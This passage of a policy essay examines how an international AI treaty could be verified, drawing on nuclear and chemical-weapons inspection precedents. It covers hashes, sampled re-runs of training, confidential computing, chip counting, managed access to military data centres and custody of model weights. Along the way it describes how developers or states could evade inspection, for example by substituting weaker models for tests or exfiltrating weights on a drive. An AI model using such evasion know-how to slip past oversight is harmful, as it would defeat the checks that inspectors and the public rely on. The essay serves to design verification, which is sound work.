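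Even a yes-or-no answer is of little use to inspectors who know nothing about the place it comes from. In a 2010 exercise, the inspectors intended to work out how they would use a device that gives such answers. The host, worried about security, gave them no plans of the building and would not discuss how the container was made. The inspectors could not tell whether the host would be able to fool the detector, so they left without working out how to use it.

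### Why neither side trusts the device

The host fears that the device will leak its secrets, perhaps through a hidden transmitter or a fault. The inspector fears that the host has added a hidden switch that turns on the green light regardless of what is in the container. Both want to be the last to examine the device before it is used, but only one can be.

The Trilateral Initiative ran into this problem early. If the IAEA supplied the equipment, the Americans and Russians would examine it using methods they would not disclose. They might reject it without giving a reason, or keep it. If they accepted it, the IAEA would have to make sure they had not altered it. The three parties agreed to design, build and test the equipment together, but the project ended before they could find out whether that was enough.

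Britain and Norway tried using spare parts to let an inspector check the measuring equipment. Before a measurement, the inspector could ask the host to swap any module, then take the removed module away and examine it. After the measurement, the inspector could check every module except the one that had processed the secret data, which is the one an inspector would most want to see.

Modern electronics make the problem worse because nobody can examine billions of microscopic transistors one by one. Kütt and Glaser (2019) report in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that no barrier had won wide acceptance after almost thirty years of research. They built one around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s whose processor has only about 4,200 transistors. The processor's designers are very unlikely to have planned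 to sabotage a warhead inspection forty years later. The machine could tell slightly different radioactive sources apart in two to three minutes.

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit with no digital chips. It has about 500 parts, each large enough to X-ray or take apart, and the raw signal passes through only 15 of them. The circuit distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium. The team has not yet worked out how two countries would certify the parts, or how to check the detector and cables attached to the circuit.

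Inspectors can use this approach in an AI inspection for simple jobs such as measuring a building's power use, but they can't re-run part of a frontier model's training on an Apple IIe. For that, they need chips as complicated as the ones they are checking.

### Comparing two objects without measuring either

Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) proposed a way to avoid recording the secret. Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea with an example in which Alice has two cups of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number without revealing that number. If each cup holds 30, she secretly puts 70 marbles in each of two buckets. Bob chooses which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each bucket. He knew that total beforehand, so he learns only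 that the cups match.

Suppose Alice cheats, with 30 marbles in one cup and 40 in the other. She can prepare buckets of 70 and 60 to bring both totals to 100, but if Bob pairs them the other way, he will count 90 and 110. He has a 50% chance of catching her in one round and about a 97% chance over five.

The warhead test uses neutrons instead of marbles. The host loads a set of detectors with the negative of the image a genuine warhead would produce. When neutrons pass through a matching warhead, the image and its negative add up to a flat, uninformative pattern. The inspector decides at the last moment which detectors to use on which object.

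In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested this with small metal cubes under a cover. The detectors hold a liquid in which neutrons leave bubbles, so they need no electronics. A matching set of cubes gave a flat pattern of about 1,200 bubbles per detector. The test clearly exposed an added steel cube, a missing one and a left-right swap. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium gave a less decisive result, a deviation with about a 1.3% probability of arising by chance.

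*Zero Knowledge Protocol*, by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, describes two serious weaknesses in the proposal. First, the method proves only that objects are alike, so a host who presented only identical dummies would pass. Inspectors therefore need at least one warhead they already trust, perhaps one they pick from a deployed missile, and they must guard it between inspections. Second, a failed test leaks information. If the neutron source did not switch on, the detectors would show the secret negative in full. The risk of a leak may deter cheating, but a slightly misaligned container could also leak an honest host's information.

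### From a treaty rule to claims that inspectors can check

Comparison is easier with AI because two digital files are either identical or not. But checking compliance with a rule such as a cap on training computation involves several claims. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the state has to show that its declared work happened as described, that the resulting models meet the rules, that its known data centres did nothing else, and that it has no hidden ones.

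American and Chinese researchers are doing similar work. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, look at how to turn the goals of AI governance into concrete claims that each country could check. Amodo, a hardware company that builds verification tools, gives examples of such claims in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. One is that a group of chips only runs finished models and does not train new ones.

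At least five technical methods could help.

| Method | What inspectors learn | What both sides must trust | Main cost | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash, a short fingerprint of a file | Whether the file has changed since a given date | The hash formula | Almost nothing | Ready |
| Re-running samples of logged work | Pass or fail for each sample | The sealed computer and its guards | Up to thousands of chips for a large site | Pilots |
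| Confidential computing, in which a chip hides data from the machine's operator | An agreed result, such as a test score | The chip's maker and its secret key | Recent chips and a joint review of the software | In commercial use, but doubtful against major powers |
| Zero-knowledge proof, mathematical evidence for one statement | Whether the statement is true | The mathematics and the software | Far more computation than the work itself | Practical for small statements |
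| Monitors on network links | Whether traffic fits the declared work | The monitor, which may handle raw secrets | Installing and guarding devices at every site | Pilots |

#### Hashes

A treaty body could keep a file's hash instead of the file itself. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents by a formula called a hash function. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. A developer could give the secretariat the hash of its training log each week.

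A hash cannot show that the log was true when it was hashed. It can also reveal a simple secret. If a state hashed its chip count for one site, a rival could hash every number up to a million and look for a match. The state can prevent this by attaching a long random number to the count before hashing and keeping that number secret.

Each government may also suspect that the other prefers a hash function it secretly knows how to break. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a prototype that combines hash functions, including a Russian standard, so that neither side has to rely on the other's choice.

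#### Re-running samples

Inspectors can check whether a log is accurate by repeating some of the work. The developer divides its log into segments and deposits a hash of each one, covering the starting model, the data, the code and the result. The inspectors then pick segments at random. A sealed computer loads the files for those segments, repeats the calculation and reports whether the result matches, so the inspectors don't have to read the files.

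Suppose a year's log has 1,000 segments of equal size, 20 of them false, and inspectors check 100 at random. The probability that the first false segment is left out of the sample is 900/1,000. If it is, the probability for the second is 899/999, and so on. Multiplying all twenty fractions gives about a 12% chance of missing every false segment, so the inspectors have about an 88% chance of catching at least one. This assumes that they always recognise a false segment when they check it. If they recognised only half of them, the chance would fall to about 64%.

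Twenty segments could hide only 2% of the site's work, and a large violation would be much easier to catch. A site with 20,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second at 40% use, can do about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations a year. A secret run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fill about 200 of the 1,000 segments, and 20 random checks would find it 99% of the time. The treaty's drafters should decide how small a violation matters before they set the sample size. According to Shea, the Trilateral Initiative's negotiators planned their sample around a loss of about 1% of the monitored plutonium.

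Checking 100 segments takes a tenth of the original computing, which for this site means about 2,000 chips running all year. Checking 20 segments would take about 400 chips. The chips must sit in a building that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart (2024) call this "a tall order" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

An honest developer can also fail a check. Chips that add the same numbers in different orders round them differently, and the small errors can grow over a long calculation. Inspectors have to accept results that are close enough, which gives a cheat some room to alter results. If 1% of honest segments still failed, a sample of 100 would produce at least one false alarm about 63% of the time. The treaty should therefore require a second run before anyone treats a failure as evidence of cheating.

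Amodo is building a pilot of such a system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. According to Baker and colleagues, one unsolved problem is how to detect code and data designed to pass a partial re-run.

#### Confidential computing

Some recent chips can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's operator cannot read. The chip then uses a secret key, built in by its maker, to sign a statement of which program it ran. Both sides can inspect a test program in advance. The developer supplies its model and the evaluator supplies the questions, both encrypted, and only the score comes out. The chip can also hash the model it tests. If the developer substitutes a weaker model, the evaluator will see that its hash differs from that of the model in public use.

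The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a version of this in which each party kept its data private from the others. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks developers and regulators could use the approach at scale today for commercial models. It could let evaluators examine training data and weights, which developers seldom show them now.

Harack does not expect it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. An attacker who extracted the key from a chip could sign false statements. In a treaty between those two countries, Chinese inspectors would also have to trust chips designed by an American company. Harack therefore suggests that the chips doing the original work should produce hashes, and that the later checks should run in a neutral data centre guarded by both countries. That would be more secure, but nobody has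 yet built such a centre for rival states.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It relies on mathematics, so the inspectors don't need to trust the prover's chips. Marleau and colleagues give the example of Alice proving to Bob that she knows the two prime factors of a very large number without disclosing them. Bob sends her a series of challenges. Alice can always answer if she knows the factors, but an impostor would fail each challenge half the time. An impostor's chance of passing 20 challenges in a row is less than one in a million.

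Newer versions replace the exchange with a single short message. The prototype in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* uses these versions to track warheads without disclosing sensitive operational details. A state could use the same technique to prove that the secret chip counts for its sites add up to its declared national total. Inspectors would still have to visit some sites to check whether the counts were true.

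Larger calculations take more computing to prove. In 2015 Marleau and colleagues estimated that proving knowledge of a message with a given hash could take hours or days. Methods have become much faster since then, but a training run is vastly larger than one hash. If a proof took only 1,000 times as much computing as the work itself, a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations would need 5 × 10²⁸ to prove. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This is true of small statements, but such proofs are no substitute for re-running samples of a frontier training run.

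#### Monitors on network links

Thousands of chips that train one model together must constantly exchange data. A network tap, a device on the cables, can copy this traffic and check whether it fits the declared work. Baker and colleagues think engineers could add some versions to existing data centres, although the strongest would need redesigned hardware. Because the tap handles the developer's raw data, the old argument about who built the device applies here too.

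A cap on the speed of the links would reveal much less. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. An outside link that carries 10 megabytes a second could send more than a thousand short written answers a second. But one full training update for a model with a trillion parameters could be about 2 terabytes, which would take more than two days to send. A group working alone could do about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations a year, or 3% of the operations cap in the example.

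The weakness is that developers are learning to train models with less communication. If they could compress each update a hundredfold and send it once a day, this link would no longer stop them, and the inspectors would have to lower the limit.

Power meters and other simple sensors reveal even less about the work. They can help show whether a site used more computing than it logged, but they may not distinguish a forbidden calculation from a permitted one if the owner has designed them to look similar.

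### What a treaty could use now

In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods they examined still needed years of research. Work has progressed since then. Amodo reports that the startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including the failures. In July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. But pilots on a few racks do not show that a system would work across a country whose government wanted to cheat.

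Scher and Thiergart also point out that inspectors can often make up for missing technology with more access. Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably have to begin that way, using hashes to preserve records for better checks later. States would accept more intrusion at first, so the treaty should specify which visits will end once a tested device can replace them.

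### Claims that remain hard to check

None of the five methods can find a computer that nobody has declared. Suppose a country has bought 500,000 advanced chips and inspectors can account for all but 3,000. That 0.6% gap might be a bookkeeping error, but if the 3,000 chips are running somewhere at the speed in the earlier example, they could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations in about 16 months.

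Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings. A chip could also help prove where it is by replying to servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds must be within about 750 kilometres of the server. However, current security would not stop a well-equipped attacker from extracting the chip's key and answering from somewhere else, according to MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 update from the research group behind Scher and Thiergart's report.

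People may be the best source of information about hidden sites. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence, all of which need little new technology. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, so a secret project with 500 engineers is riskier for a government than one with 20.

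Research is harder to monitor than large training runs because an algorithm may begin as an idea in somebody's head and need only a few chips to test. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with limits on such work. The length of the list suggests that none of them is clearly sufficient.

A yes-or-no answer leaves out most of what matters about the quality of a developer's safety work. A sealed test can prove that a model scored below 5% on a set of dangerous questions, but it can't show that they were the right questions or that a more skilful tester would have got the same result. MIRI warns that AI capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

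*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that auditors should have deep and secure access because many safety details are legitimately confidential and require expertise to interpret. Auditors might need to read internal discussions of a failed test, question the engineers and ask whether managers overruled them. Only a few cleared people would need such wide access.

Negotiators may be tempted to limit only what they can easily check. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections for underground nuclear tests, so they left them out of their test ban treaty. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recommends the episode to anyone designing limits on AI. The treaty ended the three countries' tests in the atmosphere, but all three kept testing underground for decades. An AI treaty that covered only large data centres could similarly push dangerous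 work into smaller ones.

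## How could classified military AI programs be covered?

If a treaty's inspectors could not enter military bases, governments would have a reason to move their most dangerous AI work there. Suppose a defence ministry keeps a closed data centre with 10,000 advanced chips on a military base. It tells the treaty body that the chips analyse satellite photographs and plan supply routes. A rival suspects that the ministry is training a model above a treaty cap of 5 × 10²⁵ operations. At the chip speed in the earlier examples, the site could reach that cap in less than five months.

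The treaty's drafters could exclude military AI, cover only physical quantities such as chips and power, let inspectors in under agreed limits, or leave military matters to a separate channel between the major powers.

### Excluding military AI

The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention both exclude military AI. The act does not apply to AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company, but it does cover systems sold for both military and civilian purposes. The convention's exemption is wider. It excludes all national defence matters, and governments need not apply it to activities "related to" protecting their national security interests, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions.

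Under either text, the ministry would not have to tell an outside body anything about its satellite work. If the ministry let a shipping company use its route planner, the EU's rules would apply to that use, but under the convention the government could argue that the system was still related to national security.

Excluding military programs from the treaty lets governments keep them secret, and some governments would probably refuse to sign anything broader. But it also lets each government decide what counts as military. A government could give its leading developer a defence contract, put an officer in charge of the next training run and move the project to a base, without changing its engineers, chips or code. The company could also train a smaller civilian model on the secret model's answers, and officials testing the civilian model might never learn where its abilities came from.

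A narrower exemption would cover military use of models but not their training, so the cap would apply to every training run. Inspectors would then need a way to check runs they are not allowed to see.

### Paragraph 14 and naval reactors

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with submarines. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most of its members from building nuclear weapons but allows them to build nuclear-powered submarines, which can run on uranium suitable for a bomb. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard agreement therefore lets a state remove nuclear material from the agency's checks, known as safeguards, for a permitted military use.

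The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* reproduces the procedure for taking nuclear material out of safeguards for military use. The state tells the agency about the activity and confirms that it has not promised to keep the material for peaceful use and will not make nuclear explosives with it. The two sides agree, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards, and safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The agency has to agree to the timing and the reporting, but its agreement must not involve approving the military activity or receiving "classified knowledge" of it.

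No state has yet completed such an arrangement. Australia could be the first, because it plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones under AUKUS, its 2021 pact with Britain and the United States. *Agenda item 11* (2026), a statement by Australia's mission in Vienna, indicates that in June 2026 the country's talks with the IAEA were still dealing with basic questions, such as how to define the area within which the agency accounts for nuclear material. Inspectors had already visited relevant locations in Australia and taken environmental samples, which can reveal undeclared nuclear work.

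Governments also disagree about who may discuss the arrangement. China has repeatedly put it on the agenda of the IAEA's governing board. In September Britain replied for the three partners that every state may negotiate with the agency in confidence (Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*, 2026). The partners promise to bring the finished text to the board for "appropriate action", which leaves open whether the board could reject it.

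Brazil and South Korea also have an interest in the result. Brazil is discussing "special procedures" for its naval reactor programme, as Australia's mission noted in *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*. South Korea has plans for nuclear submarines, and in November the IAEA's head welcomed South Korea's commitment to its non-proliferation obligations, according to The Korea Herald's *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026).

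An AI treaty could adapt paragraph 14 to chips. The ministry would declare that it was taking 10,000 chips out of the civilian count, promise to respect the cap, and report the total each year. However, the nuclear procedure relies on inspectors being able to detect misuse. If a state makes a bomb from submarine fuel, inspectors will find fuel missing at their next check, but a chip looks the same after it has trained a forbidden model.

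The treaty would therefore have to limit how many chips a state could exempt at one time. If the limit were 1,000, a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations on exempt chips would take about four years, and the model would probably be out of date by then. A ministry that wanted 10,000 chips would have to accept some checks on the other 9,000.

### Counting chips and power

Inspectors can count chips without learning what the chips compute. If each server holds eight chips, the ministry's 10,000 chips fill 1,250 servers. Inspectors could count the servers with the screens off and open a random sample to check that each holds eight chips.

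The site's electricity use is a second check. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site should draw about 14 megawatts at full load. If it drew 25 megawatts, the ministry would have to show what else was using the power.

These measurements show the site's capabilities but not how it is being used. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could learn more from power readings if they had temporary access to the code, because they could then match the readings to known tasks. A defence ministry would be especially reluctant to allow that access.

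The ministry might find limits on its cables easier to accept. Scher and Thiergart's scheme of 128-chip groups with slow outside connections would divide this site into about 78 groups. Each group could do no more than about 3% of a capped training run in a year, but could still run finished models that analyse photographs or plan routes. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. The ministry would have to train any large model elsewhere, under closer supervision.

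A defence ministry might object that a list of its data centres would help an enemy choose targets. It could instead give the secretariat a numbered list of hashes, each made from one site's address, its chip count and a long random number. If the ministry had 12 sites, the secretariat could draw three numbers a year, and the ministry would reveal only those three entries. The treaty would have to ban chip movements from the moment of the draw, or the ministry could move surplus chips to another base before the inspectors arrived.

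The list would have to include small sites, and a site that the ministry never declared would not be in the draw.

### Managed access

Managed access means inspection under agreed limits that let a state hide unrelated secrets while still showing compliance. The most detailed rules for it cover challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In a challenge inspection, one member asks the OPCW to inspect a suspicious site in another member's territory, even if the site is on a military base.

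Under the rules in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country. It can dispute the site's boundary, but must let the inspectors inside within 108 hours of their arrival. Nationals of the accusing and accused states may not serve on the team, although the accusing state can send an observer. The inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the accused state agrees to extend it.

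The two sides negotiate what the inspectors will see. The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether particular substances are present. It can ask the inspectors to pick a set number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms inside a sensitive building, instead of visiting them all. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

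The state must still allow as much access as it can, and it may not use these protections to hide a violation. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern another way, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

Random selection would work in the ministry's data centre if a violation were spread across several rooms. Suppose five of the building's 50 rooms hold undeclared chips. Inspectors who chose ten rooms at random would have a 69% chance of finding at least one of the five. If the ministry put all the undeclared chips in one room, the chance would fall to 20%, so inspectors should also be free to follow the power cables.

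Logging off and covering the computers would defeat the purpose of an AI inspection, because the computers are the evidence. An AI treaty could let the ministry blank its screens and cover its labels, but not hide its chips, cables or power meters. If the ministry refused to show its software, it could let a sealed computer re-run samples of its log and report only whether the results matched the log.

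The timetable suits chemical weapons better than AI. Four and a half days may not be long enough to remove every trace of nerve agent from a factory. But a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Chemical weapons inspectors can examine vehicles leaving the site, but not people or their personal cars, so ministry staff could copy the weights, wipe the machines and leave with the drive. They could not walk out with 10,000 chips. A challenge inspection would therefore be much better at checking hardware than at finding a model, unless the treaty body already held hashes of the site's logs.

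The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. Members instead asked for missions designed for particular cases, including in Syria, Ukraine and Britain. The OPCW trains inspectors for challenge inspections, but many governments have not made their own preparations. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not named an entry point for inspectors, and 107 had given no information about radio frequencies for the teams to use.

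The threat of inspection may have deterred violations, but governments also have good reasons not to request one. The accuser may expose its intelligence sources, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim innocence. The accused may also demand an inspection in return. The record can't show which reason mattered most, but it gives little reason to expect states to use such a right in an AI crisis.

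Routine visits would not require one state to accuse another of a violation. New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year on the other's bases, and both sides used them until the pandemic stopped visits in 2020. An AI treaty could give each state a smaller quota of managed visits and keep challenge inspections for emergencies.

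### A separate channel between the major powers

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues argue that civilian and military AI need separate negotiations and that civilian AI should come first. Private companies were building most of the leading models, and governments were already discussing how to regulate them. American companies invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, while the federal government invested about $3 billion. Military arms control tends to be slow and often fails. Trager and colleagues still want military talks to proceed in parallel, and they hope that civilian rules can test methods that armed forces might later accept.

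Some models are hard to classify as civilian or military. Trager and colleagues define civilian AI as all AI except what is built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes, but they also say that the distinction depends on how people apply the technology. If a defense ministry runs a company's ordinary commercial model, that model is civilian by the first test and military by the second. The first test is safer for a treaty, because under the second a developer could escape the rules by selling its model to an army. But under the first, a government could still avoid the rules by ordering the training run itself.

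The United States and China have already taken a first step towards a military channel, because Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. They could go further and let each other's officers inspect a few closed data centres. Both would risk similar secrets, and no third country would see either site. But this channel would not cover other countries' defence ministries. The two powers might also find it convenient to ignore each other's violations, and other states would have no way of knowing.

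The two powers could at least send the treaty body a yearly statement of how many chips the channel covered, how many visits took place and whether either side had an unresolved complaint. The secretariat could then subtract those chips from the national totals and check that no chips were missing from both systems.

| Option | What the treaty body learns about the closed data centre | What the ministry must reveal | An obvious way to cheat |
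|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Nothing | Nothing | Move a civilian project onto the base |
| Physical quantities | Number of chips, power use and perhaps cabling | Location and layout, to a few inspectors | Train across small or undeclared sites |
| Managed access | Whether the selected rooms and records match the declaration | Those rooms, and perhaps samples of its logs | Remove files before inspectors get in |
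| Separate channel | Whatever the two powers pass on | Possibly a lot, but only to one rival | Agree with the rival to overlook violations |

For this data centre, the best choice is probably to count the chips, limit the cables and add a yearly quota of managed visits. A separate channel would suit questions about weapons and command procedures, because few states would discuss these with a large international staff.

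### Keeping civil and military computing apart

Harack and colleagues advise governments not to build AI facilities beside sensitive equipment such as advanced military hardware, because the equipment would make later inspections harder to accept. The same reasoning applies when classified and commercial work share a building. If a ministry rents 2,000 of the 50,000 chips in a commercial data centre, it may object to inspectors entering. Moving the ministry's work elsewhere would open the other 48,000 chips to ordinary inspection.

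This advice is cheap to follow for a government choosing a new site, but expensive for one that already relies on commercial data centres. A ministry might need 2,000 chips on most days and 10,000 in a crisis. It would have to either buy 8,000 chips that usually sat idle or keep the right to take over commercial chips in an emergency, when its rivals would be most suspicious. A separate military data centre would also be an obvious target.

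To deal with the last problem, Harack and colleagues suggest research on data centres in shipping containers. Inspectors would check a container, and the armed forces could then move it to a secret location. A container with 1,000 chips would need at least about four years to finish the forbidden run alone, but ten linked containers could finish it in less than five months. A monitor would therefore only need to record the traffic on each container's outside connection, and inspectors could read the record when the container came back for maintenance. They might discover a violation months late, but they would not need to know where the container had been.

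Separating civilian from military facilities does not limit what happens on the military side. In 2006 India agreed to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under IAEA safeguards in return for access to foreign nuclear fuel and technology. Critics objected that imported fuel for those reactors would free Indian uranium for weapons. A country that bought foreign chips for its civilian data centres could similarly send all its domestic chips to the army, so a treaty would have to count both foreign and domestic chips.

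### Is military AI verifiable at an acceptable cost?

The case against is most convincing for weapons. A drone might require human approval for each strike while an inspector watched, then stop requiring it after a software update an hour later. To rule this out, inspectors would need continuing access to the drone's code, which could show an enemy how to jam or deceive it. Drones also move and may be lost in combat, so inspectors could not track them as they can a data centre. Harack and colleagues give rules on AI-enabled weapons a low rating because of problems like these.

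They are more hopeful about data centres, even though they assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive purposes and that a treaty may have to govern those uses in detail. They leave governments to decide, among other things, how long to wait before checking. A ministry could deposit hashes of its logs now and let a neutral data centre test the logs a year later, when the military plans in them were out of date. But a forbidden model could then be in service for a year before anyone found it.

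Scher and Thiergart also assume that governments with large resources will try to cheat. They would rely on physical access wherever the technology is not ready.

These views are compatible, because a limit on computing is much easier to check than a rule about how soldiers use a model. But limiting military computing might not achieve enough to justify the intrusion. A cap on training would not stop the ministry from copying a finished commercial model into its closed data centre and adapting it for weapons with a small fraction of the original computation. The cap would help if the main danger were a government secretly training a model far more powerful than the treaty allowed.

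### What a public report could state about a classified site

After a challenge inspection, the team would summarise its activities and factual findings in general terms. It would also have to assess how much access and cooperation it received and whether that was enough to carry out the inspection. The details would go into an appendix that stayed with the secretariat. The accused state would see a draft within 20 days and could ask the secretariat to keep unrelated secrets from circulating, but the secretariat would decide which changes to make. These reports go to governments, so an AI treaty would need a shorter version for the public.

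The main conclusion could be modelled on nuclear inspections. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, inspectors state how much material they could not account for and how accurate that figure is. A public report on the ministry's data centre could state that the number of chips matched the declaration to within 1%, that inspectors entered all ten rooms they had selected, and that they did not examine any software. It would not need to give the address, the number of chips or the purpose of the work.

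Such a report should not conclude that the ministry had obeyed the training cap, because 10,000 chips are enough to break it. If inspectors had also confirmed that the chips were in small groups linked only by slow cables all year, the report could say that this site was very unlikely to have done a forbidden run alone. If the ministry had closed four of the ten rooms to inspectors and offered no other proof, the report should give that number and state that the inspectors could not verify compliance.

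## Should a treaty body ever hold model weights?

Inspectors can count a defence ministry's chips without access to its models, but to find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, they have to run it, and somebody must decide whose computers it runs on. The treaty body has custody of the weights if it controls a copy of them. Inspectors can test a model without the treaty body having custody, because they can query the model for weeks and leave without a copy.

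### Five arrangements

The treaty body could keep only a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer would deposit the hash on the day it released the model, and anyone who stole the hash would gain nothing. If the model later caused harm, inspectors could use the hash to confirm that the developer was showing them the file it had released. But a hash can't restore a file that the developer has lost or wiped.

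Inspectors could also test the model at the developer's site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes visits in which an international team would check that the developer was running authorised code and evaluating its models properly. A developer might evade such a visit by hiding code, or by finishing the work in an organisation not registered as an AI developer. The developer also owns the machines, so it could load a weaker model for the test.

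Under a temporary transfer, the developer would bring the weights to a secure facility run by the treaty body, perhaps for two weeks. Inspectors would test the model on isolated computers, and both sides would then watch a technician shred the drives. That copy would be exposed to theft for only those two weeks, rather than all year as it would be if the treaty body kept it.

Under an escrow arrangement, the treaty body or a neutral host would store encrypted weights and divide the key among several parties. Neither the treaty body nor the host could run the model until enough of those parties agreed.

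The most ambitious option is a full copy that the treaty body can run whenever it likes.

### The case for custody

A developer that hosts a test can influence the result. It could give the testers too little computing power to get the model's best performance, or read their questions in its logs and train the next version to pass. A treaty body with its own copy of the weights would control both the computing power and the logs. It could also briefly retrain the model to remove its safeguards and see what a thief could do with it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects independent safety tests to require structured access to a model, "and perhaps the weights themselves".

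Inspectors can get most of these benefits without custody. The EU's evaluators can already demand the same access as a developer's own staff and have logging switched off. The remaining worry is that a developer could substitute a different model, and technology may reduce that risk. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, by October 2026 the company had built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic designed and operates the check, so a treaty body would have to examine it before relying on it.

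Custody would also preserve a record of what developers deployed. Suppose an AI agent damages a power grid, and investigators need 18 months to trace the damage to a model the developer has since retired. They would want the original weights to try to reproduce the failure. A legal duty to keep retired models would help, but the company that may be at fault would still have the only copy.

The argument for a treaty body holding weights is stronger for models that were trained in violation of the treaty. A state that secretly trained a forbidden model is a poor choice to guard it, and its rivals would not believe a promise not to use it.

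Monitoring is also easier if weights are stored in few places. Scher and Thiergart point out that many rules would require inspectors to know about every running copy of a model, which is difficult. One approach they find promising is to use strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and to monitor that data centre closely. This is a good reason to limit the number of copies, but storing the weights in the treaty body's vault would add another.

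### A draft treaty and an international monopoly

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty that comes close to giving an international body custody of model weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. A technical body could test the permitted models at its own facilities or in monitored data centres. Other governments might learn which tests it ran and receive a summary of the results, but they could not access a model they had not trained unless its owner agreed. The body's head could release more detail if that might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

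The draft's rules on training are harder to reconcile. Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from a training site, yet the state must give the technical body copies of the model on request, including the finished version. An annex would have to explain how both rules can be followed. Unless it also set a deadline for deleting the copies, the body could gradually collect a large share of the world's newly trained mid-sized models.

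Holding model weights might be tolerable under this treaty, because it caps training computation slightly below what some leading models of mid-2025 used, so the technical body would receive no models much stronger than those. A treaty that allowed frontier training would give its body a far more dangerous collection of weights.

Under an international monopoly, the body would hold the weights because it had trained them. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, recall that many scholars and policymakers preferred this solution in the early nuclear era. The American Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put the most dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Emery-Xu and colleagues think a monopoly on AI would need less invasive monitoring, though it might reduce national sovereignty.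 Inspectors would mainly have to check that nobody else had a large training site, instead of working out what each site was computing. Emery-Xu and colleagues say it is too soon to tell whether a monopoly would be more feasible than verified limits or a non-proliferation treaty.

Belfield proposes a smaller joint project, led by the United States and its allies. The project could let users reach its model over a network, or send the weights to licensed organisations in each member country. The choice greatly affects security. If ten countries each had a 2% chance of losing their copy in a given year, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one of them would.

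### The case against custody

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file. A link that carries 10 gigabits a second could copy it in about 13 minutes.

A test facility could slow the theft of model weights over its network by limiting the speed of its outgoing connection. Testers mostly need to read text, and 4,000 bytes a second is enough for several hundred words each second. At that speed, a one-terabyte file of weights would take about eight years to leak. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

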